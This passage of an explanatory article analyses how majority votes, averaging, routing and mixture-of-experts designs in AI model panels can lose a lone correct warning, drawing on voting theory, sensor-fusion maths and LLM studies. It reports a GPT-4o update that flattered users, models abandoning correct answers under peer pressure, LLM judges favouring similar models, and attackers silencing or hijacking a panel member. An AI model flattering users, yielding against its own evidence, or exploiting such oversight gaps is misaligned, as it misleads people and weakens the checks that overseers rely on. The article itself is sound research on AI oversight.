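# How aggregation rules in model ensembles and mixture-of-experts models hide minority signals

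## How combined models can lose a lone warning

In machine learning, an *ensemble* is a group of complete models that all process the same input and whose outputs are combined into one. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure for combining them, such as a majority vote or an average. Engineers build ensembles out of image classifiers, weather simulations and large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The combined output is usually more accurate than a typical member's, but it contains much less information than the separate outputs. The lost information is often a *minority signal*, which is information from one or a few members that differs from what most members output. If that signal was a correct warning of danger, the ensemble can do worse than its best-informed member would have done alone.

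### Why developers combine models

One reason to combine models is accuracy, since averaging their estimates cancels some of the random error in each. If ten models' estimates scatter independently around the true value, the typical error of their average is about a third of a single model's (one divided by the square root of ten). According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the benefit may level off as more models are added and is generally greater when the models make different errors. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share.

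Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured both the gain and the loss from majority voting. They had a small LLM attempt each problem from a mathematics competition for American high-school students eight times, and took the most frequent answer. A single attempt was right 50.9% of the time and the majority answer 67.9% of the time. Yet at least one of the eight attempts was right 76.5% of the time, so the vote discarded a correct answer in roughly one set of eight in twelve. On a harder competition, voting raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.7%, while 44.3% of the sets contained a correct answer. Recovering these lost answers is difficult mainly because nobody looking at eight conflicting answers can tell which one is correct.

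The other motive is to save computation. An ensemble of ten similar models takes about ten times as much computation to run as one of them. Designers who want the variety with less computation build systems that hold many models, or many parts of a model, and run only a few of them on any given input.

### What a system can combine

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts LLM ensembles by when the combining happens. Some systems choose one model for each question before any model has answered. Others average the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step of writing the answer, and feed the result back to all the models. A third group combines complete answers. A program can count verdicts such as "safe" or "unsafe", and it can average probabilities. Free text is harder to combine, so a further model usually reads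 all the answers and writes a summary.

Developers can also combine the weights of several models, the numbers that each model learned in training, instead of their outputs. This is called *merging*, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a neighbouring field. It produces a single new model, so there are no separate members left to disagree.

Despite its name, a *mixture-of-experts (MoE) model* is one neural network and not much like an ensemble. Many of its layers contain several sub-networks, called *experts*, and a small additional network, the *router*, which scores the experts for each token. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, the layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and passes on a weighted sum of their outputs. The word "expert" is misleading because it suggests a specialist with opinions, while these outputs are only vectors, lists of numbers that are combined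 as input to the next layer.

*Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts ensembles with MoE models. An ensemble combines finished predictions, in the same way for every input, and takes more compute than a single model. An MoE model combines internal vectors, selects different experts for different inputs, and takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary network without the extra experts. This efficiency explains why MoE models have spread. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the design the main way production systems decouple a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. In image classification tests, Allingham and colleagues got their best predictions from ensembles of MoE models. A panel of LLMs today may well have this structure, in which case information can be lost inside each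 member and again when the members' outputs are combined.

### One output, many possible reports

Suppose ten models estimate whether a proposed action will cause serious harm. Nine put the probability at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 50%.

In a majority vote where each model votes "harm" if its estimate is above 10%, the panel votes nine to one for "no harm". The output would be the same if the vote were ten to nothing or six to four. Ten yes-or-no votes can fall in 1,024 ways, and 638 of them lead to "no harm" (counting a tie as "no harm"). Averaging keeps more information, but not enough to distinguish a lone warning from agreement. The mean of the panel's estimates is 5.09%, the same as if all ten models had reported 5.09%. The two situations call for different responses, because ten matching estimates show agreement on a moderate risk, while a single high estimate means that one model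 has either detected something the other nine missed or malfunctioned.

An aggregation rule of this kind is a many-to-one function, so it has no inverse. An operator cannot tell from the output which models dissented, or whether any did, and needs the individual reports to find out.

A written summary could mention the dissent, and some products try to make sure that it does. In Council, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot research assistant, one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report, and a third model, acting as judge, summarises where the two agree and where they diverge. But a summary can also omit or play down disagreement, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that this has happened.

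### Five fates of a lone report

The tenth model's 50% can disappear in several ways, and they need different remedies.

A lone warning can be outvoted when models decide by majority. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined systems in which several LLMs play medical specialists and confer on a case. In one radiology case, a minority correctly identified enlarged ventricles, but the system kept the majority answer, "normal", which had two votes. The systems suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of the audited cases. That figure is rough because an automated auditor did the counting, and medical experts who checked 200 of its flags, spread over ten kinds of failure, rejected 48.

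Averaging can also dilute a warning. In weather forecasting, meteorologists run dozens of simulations from slightly different starting conditions. *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide to the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a case in which every simulation contains an intense storm with gale-force winds, but each in a different place. Because the positions differ, the average map shows a shallow depression and weak winds, hiding a danger that every simulation predicts. Averaging weakens the signal even more when only one simulation contains the storm.

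A lone warning can also be lost because it is never computed. If a system chooses one of the ten models in advance, by topic or by price, and the choice is one of the other nine, the tenth model never receives the question. MoE models make a similar choice for every token. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that Kimi (2026) introduced as the largest of its kind, has 896 experts and runs 16 of them per token, so the other 880 produce nothing for that token. Kimi puts the active share at 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, a little under 4%. Most of the unused experts probably had nothing useful to add, but the output contains no trace of what they would have contributed, and finding out would take a second run with different experts.

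A model may withdraw its report under social pressure if it sees other models' answers before giving its final one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked LLMs to complete factual statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands is". They kept the questions that a model answered correctly alone, then showed it three scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The four models tested switched to the peers' answer in 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of cases. Ni and Zou also decoded the models' internal activity at the moment of the second answer. In three of the four models, the runs that had switched still carried a trace of the original unstated premise (Spain, in this example), strongly in one model and more weakly in two. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Either way, when a model switches, a count of the final answers is unanimous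 and suggests more agreement than there was in what the models computed.

Finally, a report can be *recorded but ignored*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Before launch, the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none had explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, which made their reports easy to discount. The company weighed these reports against the favourable results, launched the update, and began to withdraw it within days. It later called the launch "the wrong call". The members in this case were human testers and test suites, and the aggregation rule was a management decision, but the structure is the same as the panel's.

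A different aggregation rule can recover a warning hidden by a vote or an average, because the warning still exists when the answers are combined. No rule for combining final answers can recover a warning that was never computed, or one that a model withdrew before giving its final answer, so the remedy for those losses has to come earlier. A warning that was recorded and then set aside needs no new computation, only a procedure that requires someone to act on it.

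### False alarms and misses

A warning system can fail to warn of a real danger, which is a *miss*, or warn when there is no danger, which is a *false alarm*. If the action before the ten-model panel is harmful, the majority vote produces a miss. Operators could prevent it by stopping every action to which any single model assigns more than a 10% probability of harm, but then the panel would raise every false alarm that any of its ten members raises.

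Preserving dissent is not good in itself, because a minority signal may be a correct warning or just noise. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and looked at those on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answer, 37% of the answers changed. With other models, the share ranged from 12% to 74%. A lone dissent from such a model might disappear if the model were asked again.

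An answer that survives this request to reconsider may also be a stable error. Among such answers, Hao and colleagues counted 960 that changed to another copy's answer once the copies could see one another's choices. Of these changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. A rule against yielding to peers would have saved the 295 correct answers but kept the 349 mistakes. They tried roughly this kind of intervention, discouraging switching regardless of who was right. It suppressed good and bad changes alike and brought no detectable gain in accuracy. These results fit the remark in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that debate may expose errors or suppress correct minority opinions, since both happened in similar amounts.

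A minority signal may also be sabotage. If one model can halt an action, anyone who controls one model can halt every action by having it report 50% each time. An attacker might instead silence the one model that would have given the warning. Defenses against the first attack tend to require more than one model to trigger an alarm, which makes the second attack easier.

Deciding whether the tenth model should override the other nine therefore requires knowing how often it reports 50% when there is danger and how often it does so when there is none. The panel's ten numbers do not include this information.

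## When one warning should outweigh many silences

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of dangerous cases in which it raises the alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases in which it does. If an operator knows both rates for every detector in a panel, the probability of danger before any detector reports, and how much harm each kind of error does, they can use decision theory to find the best way to combine the reports. Operators rarely know all of this, but the ideal rule is still a useful standard for judging the simpler rules they use instead.

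### Adding up the evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a report is the probability of that report when there is danger divided by its probability when there is none. For an alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a silence, it is the share of dangers the detector misses divided by the share of safe cases in which it stays silent.

If a detector catches 20% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20 (20% divided by 1%) and its silence has a ratio of about 0.81 (80% divided by 99%). A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) that a positive report is no evidence if it is equally likely in dangerous and safe cases.

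Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works most simply with odds. The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

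log odds of danger = log prior odds + sum of the members' log-likelihood ratios

The *prior* odds are the odds before any report arrives. Independence here means that among dangerous cases, one detector's alarm doesn't make another's more or less likely, and that the same holds among safe cases. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula for panels of LLM judges (models that grade other models' answers). It covers the simple case where each judge is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct.

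### From probability to action

Suppose the operator can either stop an action or let it proceed. Stopping a safe action costs C_fa, the cost of a false alarm. Allowing a dangerous one costs C_miss. If the probability of danger is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa and proceeding has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The operator should stop an action when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds a threshold, which depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the operator should stop even an action that is 97% likely to be safe.

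### The voting theorem and the sensor rule

Economists and engineers have different versions of this rule. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published theirs in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which considers a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability, and who must choose between two options. The best rule is a weighted majority vote, in which a member who is right with probability p has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). With these weights, a member who is right 95% of the time outvotes four members who are each right 65% of the time, but not five. Their *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984) added a term for the prior odds and another for the stakes, so the formula covers both steps above.

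Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, give an example of how equal votes can produce a wrong decision. Two members of a committee are each wrong one time in three, and the third is never wrong. A simple majority is right in eight cases out of nine. In the remaining case, both fallible members are wrong and outvote the third. The weighted rule avoids this error by always following the infallible member.

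Nitzan and Paroush assume that members judge independently, that nobody abstains and that the group knows how accurate each member is. They also assume that a member is equally accurate whichever option is correct. This last assumption suits many committees but not warning systems, because it gives a member's silence the same weight as its alarm. In a panel of equally accurate members, nine silences would then outweigh one alarm unless the prior or the stakes favored the alarm strongly enough.

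In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) derived a rule for a central computer that receives a yes-or-no decision from each of several sensors. The rule treats each sensor's false-alarm rate and miss rate separately. As Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias explain in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (1987), an alarm counts towards danger by the logarithm of the ratio of the sensor's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. A silence counts against danger by a different amount, which depends on how rarely the sensor misses. The computer adds up these weights and compares the total with a threshold based on the prior probability of danger and how harmful each kind of error would be.

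According to Abdelkader and colleagues, Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal for fixed, independent yes-or-no decisions whose probabilities are known. It is optimal only among rules that use those decisions alone, which omit the strength of the underlying signals. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated the resulting loss for four sensors that each detect 95% of targets with a 5% false-alarm rate. Combining the sensors' raw measurements instead of their decisions cut false alarms from 1.4% to 0.1% and raised detection from 99.95% to 99.98%.

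### Two panels with the same vote

In a hypothetical system, ten identical, independent detectors watch for a danger that is present in 1% of cases. A miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so acting is justified when the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. One detector raises the alarm and nine stay silent.

Suppose first that the detectors are insensitive, like the one described above: each catches 20% of dangers and raises false alarms 1% of the time. One alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 20. Each silence multiplies them by 0.808, so nine silences multiply them by 0.147. Together, the alarm and the nine silences multiply the odds by about 2.9, which raises the probability of danger from 1% to 2.9%. That is above the threshold, so the operator should stop.

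If the ten detectors are instead sensitive ones that catch 90% of dangers and raise false alarms 10% of the time, a single alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 9, but each of the nine silences divides them by 9. The combined likelihood ratio is about 2 in 100 million, so the operator should ignore the alarm.

| | Insensitive detectors | Sensitive detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20% | 90% |
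| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 20 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a silence | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio of one alarm and nine silences | 2.9 | 0.00000002 |
| Resulting probability of danger | 2.9% | about 1 in 4 billion |
| Alarms needed to justify stopping | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A real danger would set off about nine of the ten sensitive detectors, so it would be unlikely to set off only one. In a safe case, exactly one of the ten raises a false alarm 39% of the time. A real danger would set off only about two of the insensitive detectors, so a single alarm from that group is close to what a real danger would produce.

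Both panels vote nine to one, so the vote count alone cannot determine what to do. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) note in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that when sensors and their decision rules are identical, the ideal rule reduces to a *k-of-n rule*, which raises the alarm when at least k of the n sensors do. Counting is then enough, but the right k depends on the detectors. Here it is one for the insensitive panel and six for the sensitive panel.

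A single accuracy score can hide this difference. An insensitive detector is right in 98% of cases because it is nearly always silent and nearly all cases are safe. An operator who put that 98% into Nitzan and Paroush's formula would get a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 80 trillion for one alarm and nine silences. The correct ratio is 2.9.

The same problem could arise with LLM panels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive ideal weights for models that answer multiple-choice questions, and conclude that majority voting is optimal when the models are equally accurate. They first shuffle the option labels so that each model is equally accurate whichever label is correct. This is harmless when the options are interchangeable, but "danger" and "no danger" are not, and shuffling them would average away the difference in how much an alarm and a silence should count.

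### The case for letting a lone warning prevail

The argument that a lone safety warning should prevail has four premises:

1. The alarm is informative, meaning that it is much more probable if there is danger than if there is none.
2. The other members' silence is only weak evidence of safety.
3. A miss costs far more than a false alarm.
4. The member that raised the alarm is honest, meaning that its report reflects what it detected and nobody has tampered with it.

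If all four hold strongly enough, the conclusion follows from the arithmetic above. None of them holds automatically.

**The alarm is informative.** A detector can satisfy this premise even if it is poor at finding danger. The insensitive detector misses four dangers in five, yet its alarm is stronger evidence than the sensitive detector's because it rarely goes off without cause. Frequent false alarms make a warning uninformative. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition. This physician diagnoses most of the patients who have the condition but also many who do not, so a diagnosis deserves less weight than an all-clear. A dissent from an LLM may be similarly uninformative if the model would drop it when asked to reconsider, as models did with many answers in Hao and colleagues' tests.

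Silence is weak evidence of safety when a detector misses most dangers, but not when it catches most of them. Its weight also depends on why the member was silent. A model that never received the question, or a sensor that was switched off, would have been silent whether or not there was danger, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and it should not count as a vote for safety. Nitzan and Paroush's theorem does not cover such members, because it assumes that everyone chooses a side. Abdelkader and colleagues describe sensor networks in which a sensor saves energy by transmitting nothing when its measurement is ambiguous. The central computer in such a network should treat a missing report as "uncertain" rather than "safe".

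Specialisation can make silence even weaker evidence. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of danger, and each of ten detectors catches every case of one kind and none of the others, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A real danger then normally sets off one detector while the other nine stay silent. The nine silences are not evidence against the alarm, which has a likelihood ratio of 10. The standard formula would put the ratio at only about 4, because it relies on the detectors being independent. They are not independent, since when one of them catches a danger, the others cannot.

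**A miss is far worse than a false alarm.** How much worse it must be depends on the panel. With the ten insensitive detectors, one alarm justifies stopping only if a miss is at least 34 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that, the operator should wait for a second alarm. Above about 830 times, the operator should stop even when all ten detectors are silent, so the panel makes no difference. Nitzan and Paroush find the same limit in their own model, where the decision maker should not consult the consultants if the prior and the stakes together outweigh all their votes.

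Even when a lone warning should prevail, it will usually be wrong. At a 2.9% probability of danger, about 97 of every 100 stops are unnecessary. The stops are still justified in the example because letting all 100 actions proceed would lead to about three misses, which would do as much harm as 145 false alarms. In other settings, a false alarm is the worse error. Nitzan and Paroush point to criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person may be worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a lone vote to convict should count for less.

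**The member is honest.** Even a small doubt about this can change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the insensitive detector that raised the alarm and makes it go off every time. This possibility cuts the likelihood ratio of its alarm from 20 to about 10. The probability of danger after nine silences is then 1.5%, which is below the threshold. The ideal rule can still use a member that is consistently wrong. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), a judge that does worse than random guessing receives a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite side. An attacker can defeat this correction by keeping the member's reports accurate until the attack.

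Members may also misreport without malice. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that when a rule counts all votes equally, less competent members can sometimes improve the group's decision by ignoring their own judgment. They have no reason to do so under the ideal weighted rule, because the weights already account for their lower competence.

### Why the ideal rule is hard to apply

Small errors in the rates can reverse the decision. If the insensitive detectors' false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, one alarm and nine silences would imply a 1.6% probability of danger, and the operator should let the action proceed. If the false-alarm rate were 1% but the detectors caught 30% of dangers instead of 20%, the probability would be 1.3%, because silences from more sensitive detectors are stronger evidence of safety. Distinguishing such rates takes a lot of data. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate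 has a 40% chance of producing at most one false alarm in 100 safe cases, which would make its rate appear to be 1% or less.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when a group must estimate its members' accuracies from past performance, no rule is best for all possible accuracies. Using these estimates in the ideal rule's formula is risky when records are short, since a member who makes no mistakes in a brief test gets an infinite weight and could overrule any number of others. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but it cannot exploit a single highly competent member as the ideal rule does.

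The detection rate is especially hard to estimate when dangers are rare. Operators can measure false alarms on ordinary safe cases, but the detection rate depends on features of the unknown event, as *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) points out. If 1% of cases are dangerous, 2,000 cases contain about 20 dangers, of which an insensitive detector catches about four. A danger that has never occurred provides no data, and a staged test may not resemble the real event.

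The prior probability of danger may be just as uncertain. Thomopoulos and colleagues avoid the need for a prior or a cost ratio by using a Neyman–Pearson test, which fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole panel and then catches as many dangers as possible within that limit. In general, the operator still needs to know each detector's detection and false-alarm rates.

Some methods estimate detectors' error rates without knowing the true answers. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes one that checks each detector against the combined decision of all the others, after sorting those decisions into reliable and unreliable ones. This is a poor way to assess a detector that detects what the others miss. Whenever the others' combined decision is wrong but classed as reliable, the method counts that detector's correct warning as a false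 alarm and gives its future warnings less weight.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a method that infers LLM judges' error rates from the pattern of their votes. On one of four datasets, the method was right 70.7% of the time and a plain majority vote 72.0%. On the others, it made little difference. The paper attributes the worse result to highly correlated errors among the judges.

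Even accurate average rates may not apply to the case at hand. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examined seven LLM judges that checked whether computer code was correct. They rejected 7.5% of correct code on most questions but 33.7% on those where the vote was close. An operator who used the overall average would trust a rejection too much when one vote could change the outcome.

Finally, the members of a panel are seldom independent. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush call their assumption of independence "clearly very restrictive", and show that members who only copy others should have no weight. If eight of the nine silent detectors in the sensitive panel were copying the ninth, the likelihood ratio would rise to 1 from 2 in 100 million, and the probability of danger would return to 1%, where it was before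 any detector reported. Dependence is usually less extreme, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten LLM judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) gives an exact rule for dependent detectors by extending Chair and Varshney's formula to include the correlations within every pair, trio and larger group of detectors. For ten detectors, the rule requires 1,013 correlations for dangerous cases and another 1,013 for safe ones, far more than anyone could estimate from 20 recorded dangers.

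## Voting, from majority rule to a single veto

Operators who lack the figures the ideal rule needs usually count votes instead. Most ways of counting are k-of-n rules, where k votes out of n are enough to trigger action. For ten members, a simple majority means k = 6 and a single veto means k = 1.

A supermajority rule can suppress a minority's warning or let it through, depending on what the supermajority must agree to. If eight of ten members must agree that there is danger before anything stops, k is eight. If eight of ten must approve an action before it goes ahead, three objections block it, so k is three. In general, requiring m approvals out of n means that n − m + 1 objections raise the alarm.

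These two ways of stating a rule are equivalent only if everybody votes. A missing vote acts as an objection when the rule counts approvals, and as an approval when it counts objections.

### What each threshold catches

If n independent detectors each raise the alarm with probability q, the probability that at least k of them do is

P(at least k alarms) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

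where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of n. For the ten insensitive detectors described earlier, q is 20% when there is danger and 1% when there is none. For a single veto, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − q)^n. The veto therefore catches 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of dangers and stops 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of safe cases.

The last column of the table gives the total harm in 10,000 cases, measured in false alarms. The total uses the same assumptions as before: 1% of cases are dangerous, and a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms.

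| Alarms required | Dangers caught | Safe cases stopped | Harm per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 89% | 9.6% | 1,480 |
| 2 of 10 | 62% | 0.43% | 1,920 |
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 0.01% | 3,390 |
| 4 of 10 | 12% | 0.0002% | 4,400 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | almost none | 4,970 |

Letting every case proceed would cost 5,000, so this panel is almost worthless under a majority vote. For the ten sensitive detectors, which each catch 90% of dangers and flag 10% of safe cases, a majority vote works better than a single veto. A single veto would stop 65% of safe cases, while a six-vote majority stops only 0.015% and still catches 99.8% of dangers.

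### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the first jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as a theorem about majority votes between two options. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half (*competence*), and that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is (*independence*). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

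In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to p, the chance that each voter is right. If p is 60%, the majority among 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and the majority among 101 voters is right 98% of the time. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

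In the dangerous cases that matter here, each insensitive detector is right only 20% of the time, so it fails the competence assumption despite its 98% overall accuracy. A majority vote of three detectors catches 10% of dangers, and a majority vote of eleven catches 1%. Overall accuracy still rises to 99.0%, because the majority vote almost never raises a false alarm. An operator who tracked only accuracy would conclude that adding detectors had improved the system.

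The independence assumption fails even more often. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove, from premises they consider more defensible, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

### The effective number of voters

Members of a panel have *correlated errors* when they tend to make errors on the same inputs. The correlation r between two members' errors is 0 if an error by one gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always err together. If n members have the same error variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

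s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent members has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members to which the panel is equivalent:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten voters with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more voters helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for samples whose respondents resemble one another.

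The formula describes how much steadier an average becomes as members are added, but it does not directly give the share of dangers a voting rule will catch. Suppose that in half the cases the ten insensitive detectors all copy the output of one of them, and in the other half they work independently. Their correlation is then 0.5 among dangerous cases and also among safe ones. A single veto now catches 55% of dangers instead of 89%, and stops 5.3% of safe cases instead of 9.6%. A six-vote majority catches 10% of dangers instead of 0.6%.

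Correlation hurts the veto but helps the majority vote, at least when the detectors are insensitive. A veto gains from extra members only if they detect different dangers. A majority vote needs six of the ten detectors to catch the same danger, which insensitive detectors rarely do unless their detections are correlated. If all ten were exact copies, every k-of-n rule would catch 20% of dangers and have a 1% false alarm rate.

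### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

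Some of this agreement would occur even if the models were unrelated, because many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for such shared features.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their similarity score compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

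similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

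They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's free-text answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect appeared in all nine judges tested and remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that favors similar models is unlikely to reject a mistake that it would make itself.

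Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of majority voting. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view among 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member.

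Even a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it appeared. The nine judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be cases where people also disagree. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

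In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more votes help when nobody can check the answers. They gave five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, four sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question when pooled. None of the five voting rules they tried, some of which weighted votes by the models' stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as guessing.

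The question sets were small, with 100 questions in three of them and 35 in the expert set, so the test could have missed modest gains. On the factual questions, voting seemed to help one model, whose accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.9%, while another stayed at 61%. Yes-or-no questions are also hard for voting because every wrong answer is the same. In mathematics, wrong answers can be spread over many values, which may be why voting helped so much on the competition problems described earlier.

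Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then tested whether models' answers correlate when there is no right answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. The correlation between some pairs of models reached 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, so the researchers attribute it to response habits that the models acquired in similar training.

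An operator might hope to avoid shared errors by combining models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If either model can veto a claim, this is exactly the veto's miss rate. For two models that wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose errors have correlation r, it is

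p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and cutting that 20% to 15% reduces the joint miss rate to 6.8%. An operator choosing a second model may therefore gain more by picking a more accurate one than by picking a different brand.

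When every member misses a danger, no k-of-n rule can detect it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail together. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted joint failure on only 2.3% of the problems.

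The measured rate is based on 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen had already replaced an automatic grader that misread wordy answers, but some of the 17 may still reflect grading faults or errors in the answer key. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. With the ten insensitive detectors, the duplication described above makes all ten miss 45% of dangers. If some dangers are instead harder than others for every detector, one plausible model with the same r of 0.5 has all ten missing 54%. An operator therefore has to count joint misses directly to know what a veto will miss.

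### Fourteen judges and a minority veto

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared a majority vote with a minority veto on a task where the judges were too lenient. Fourteen LLMs each wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs they had written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and five of those six sets took about 200 hours to label.

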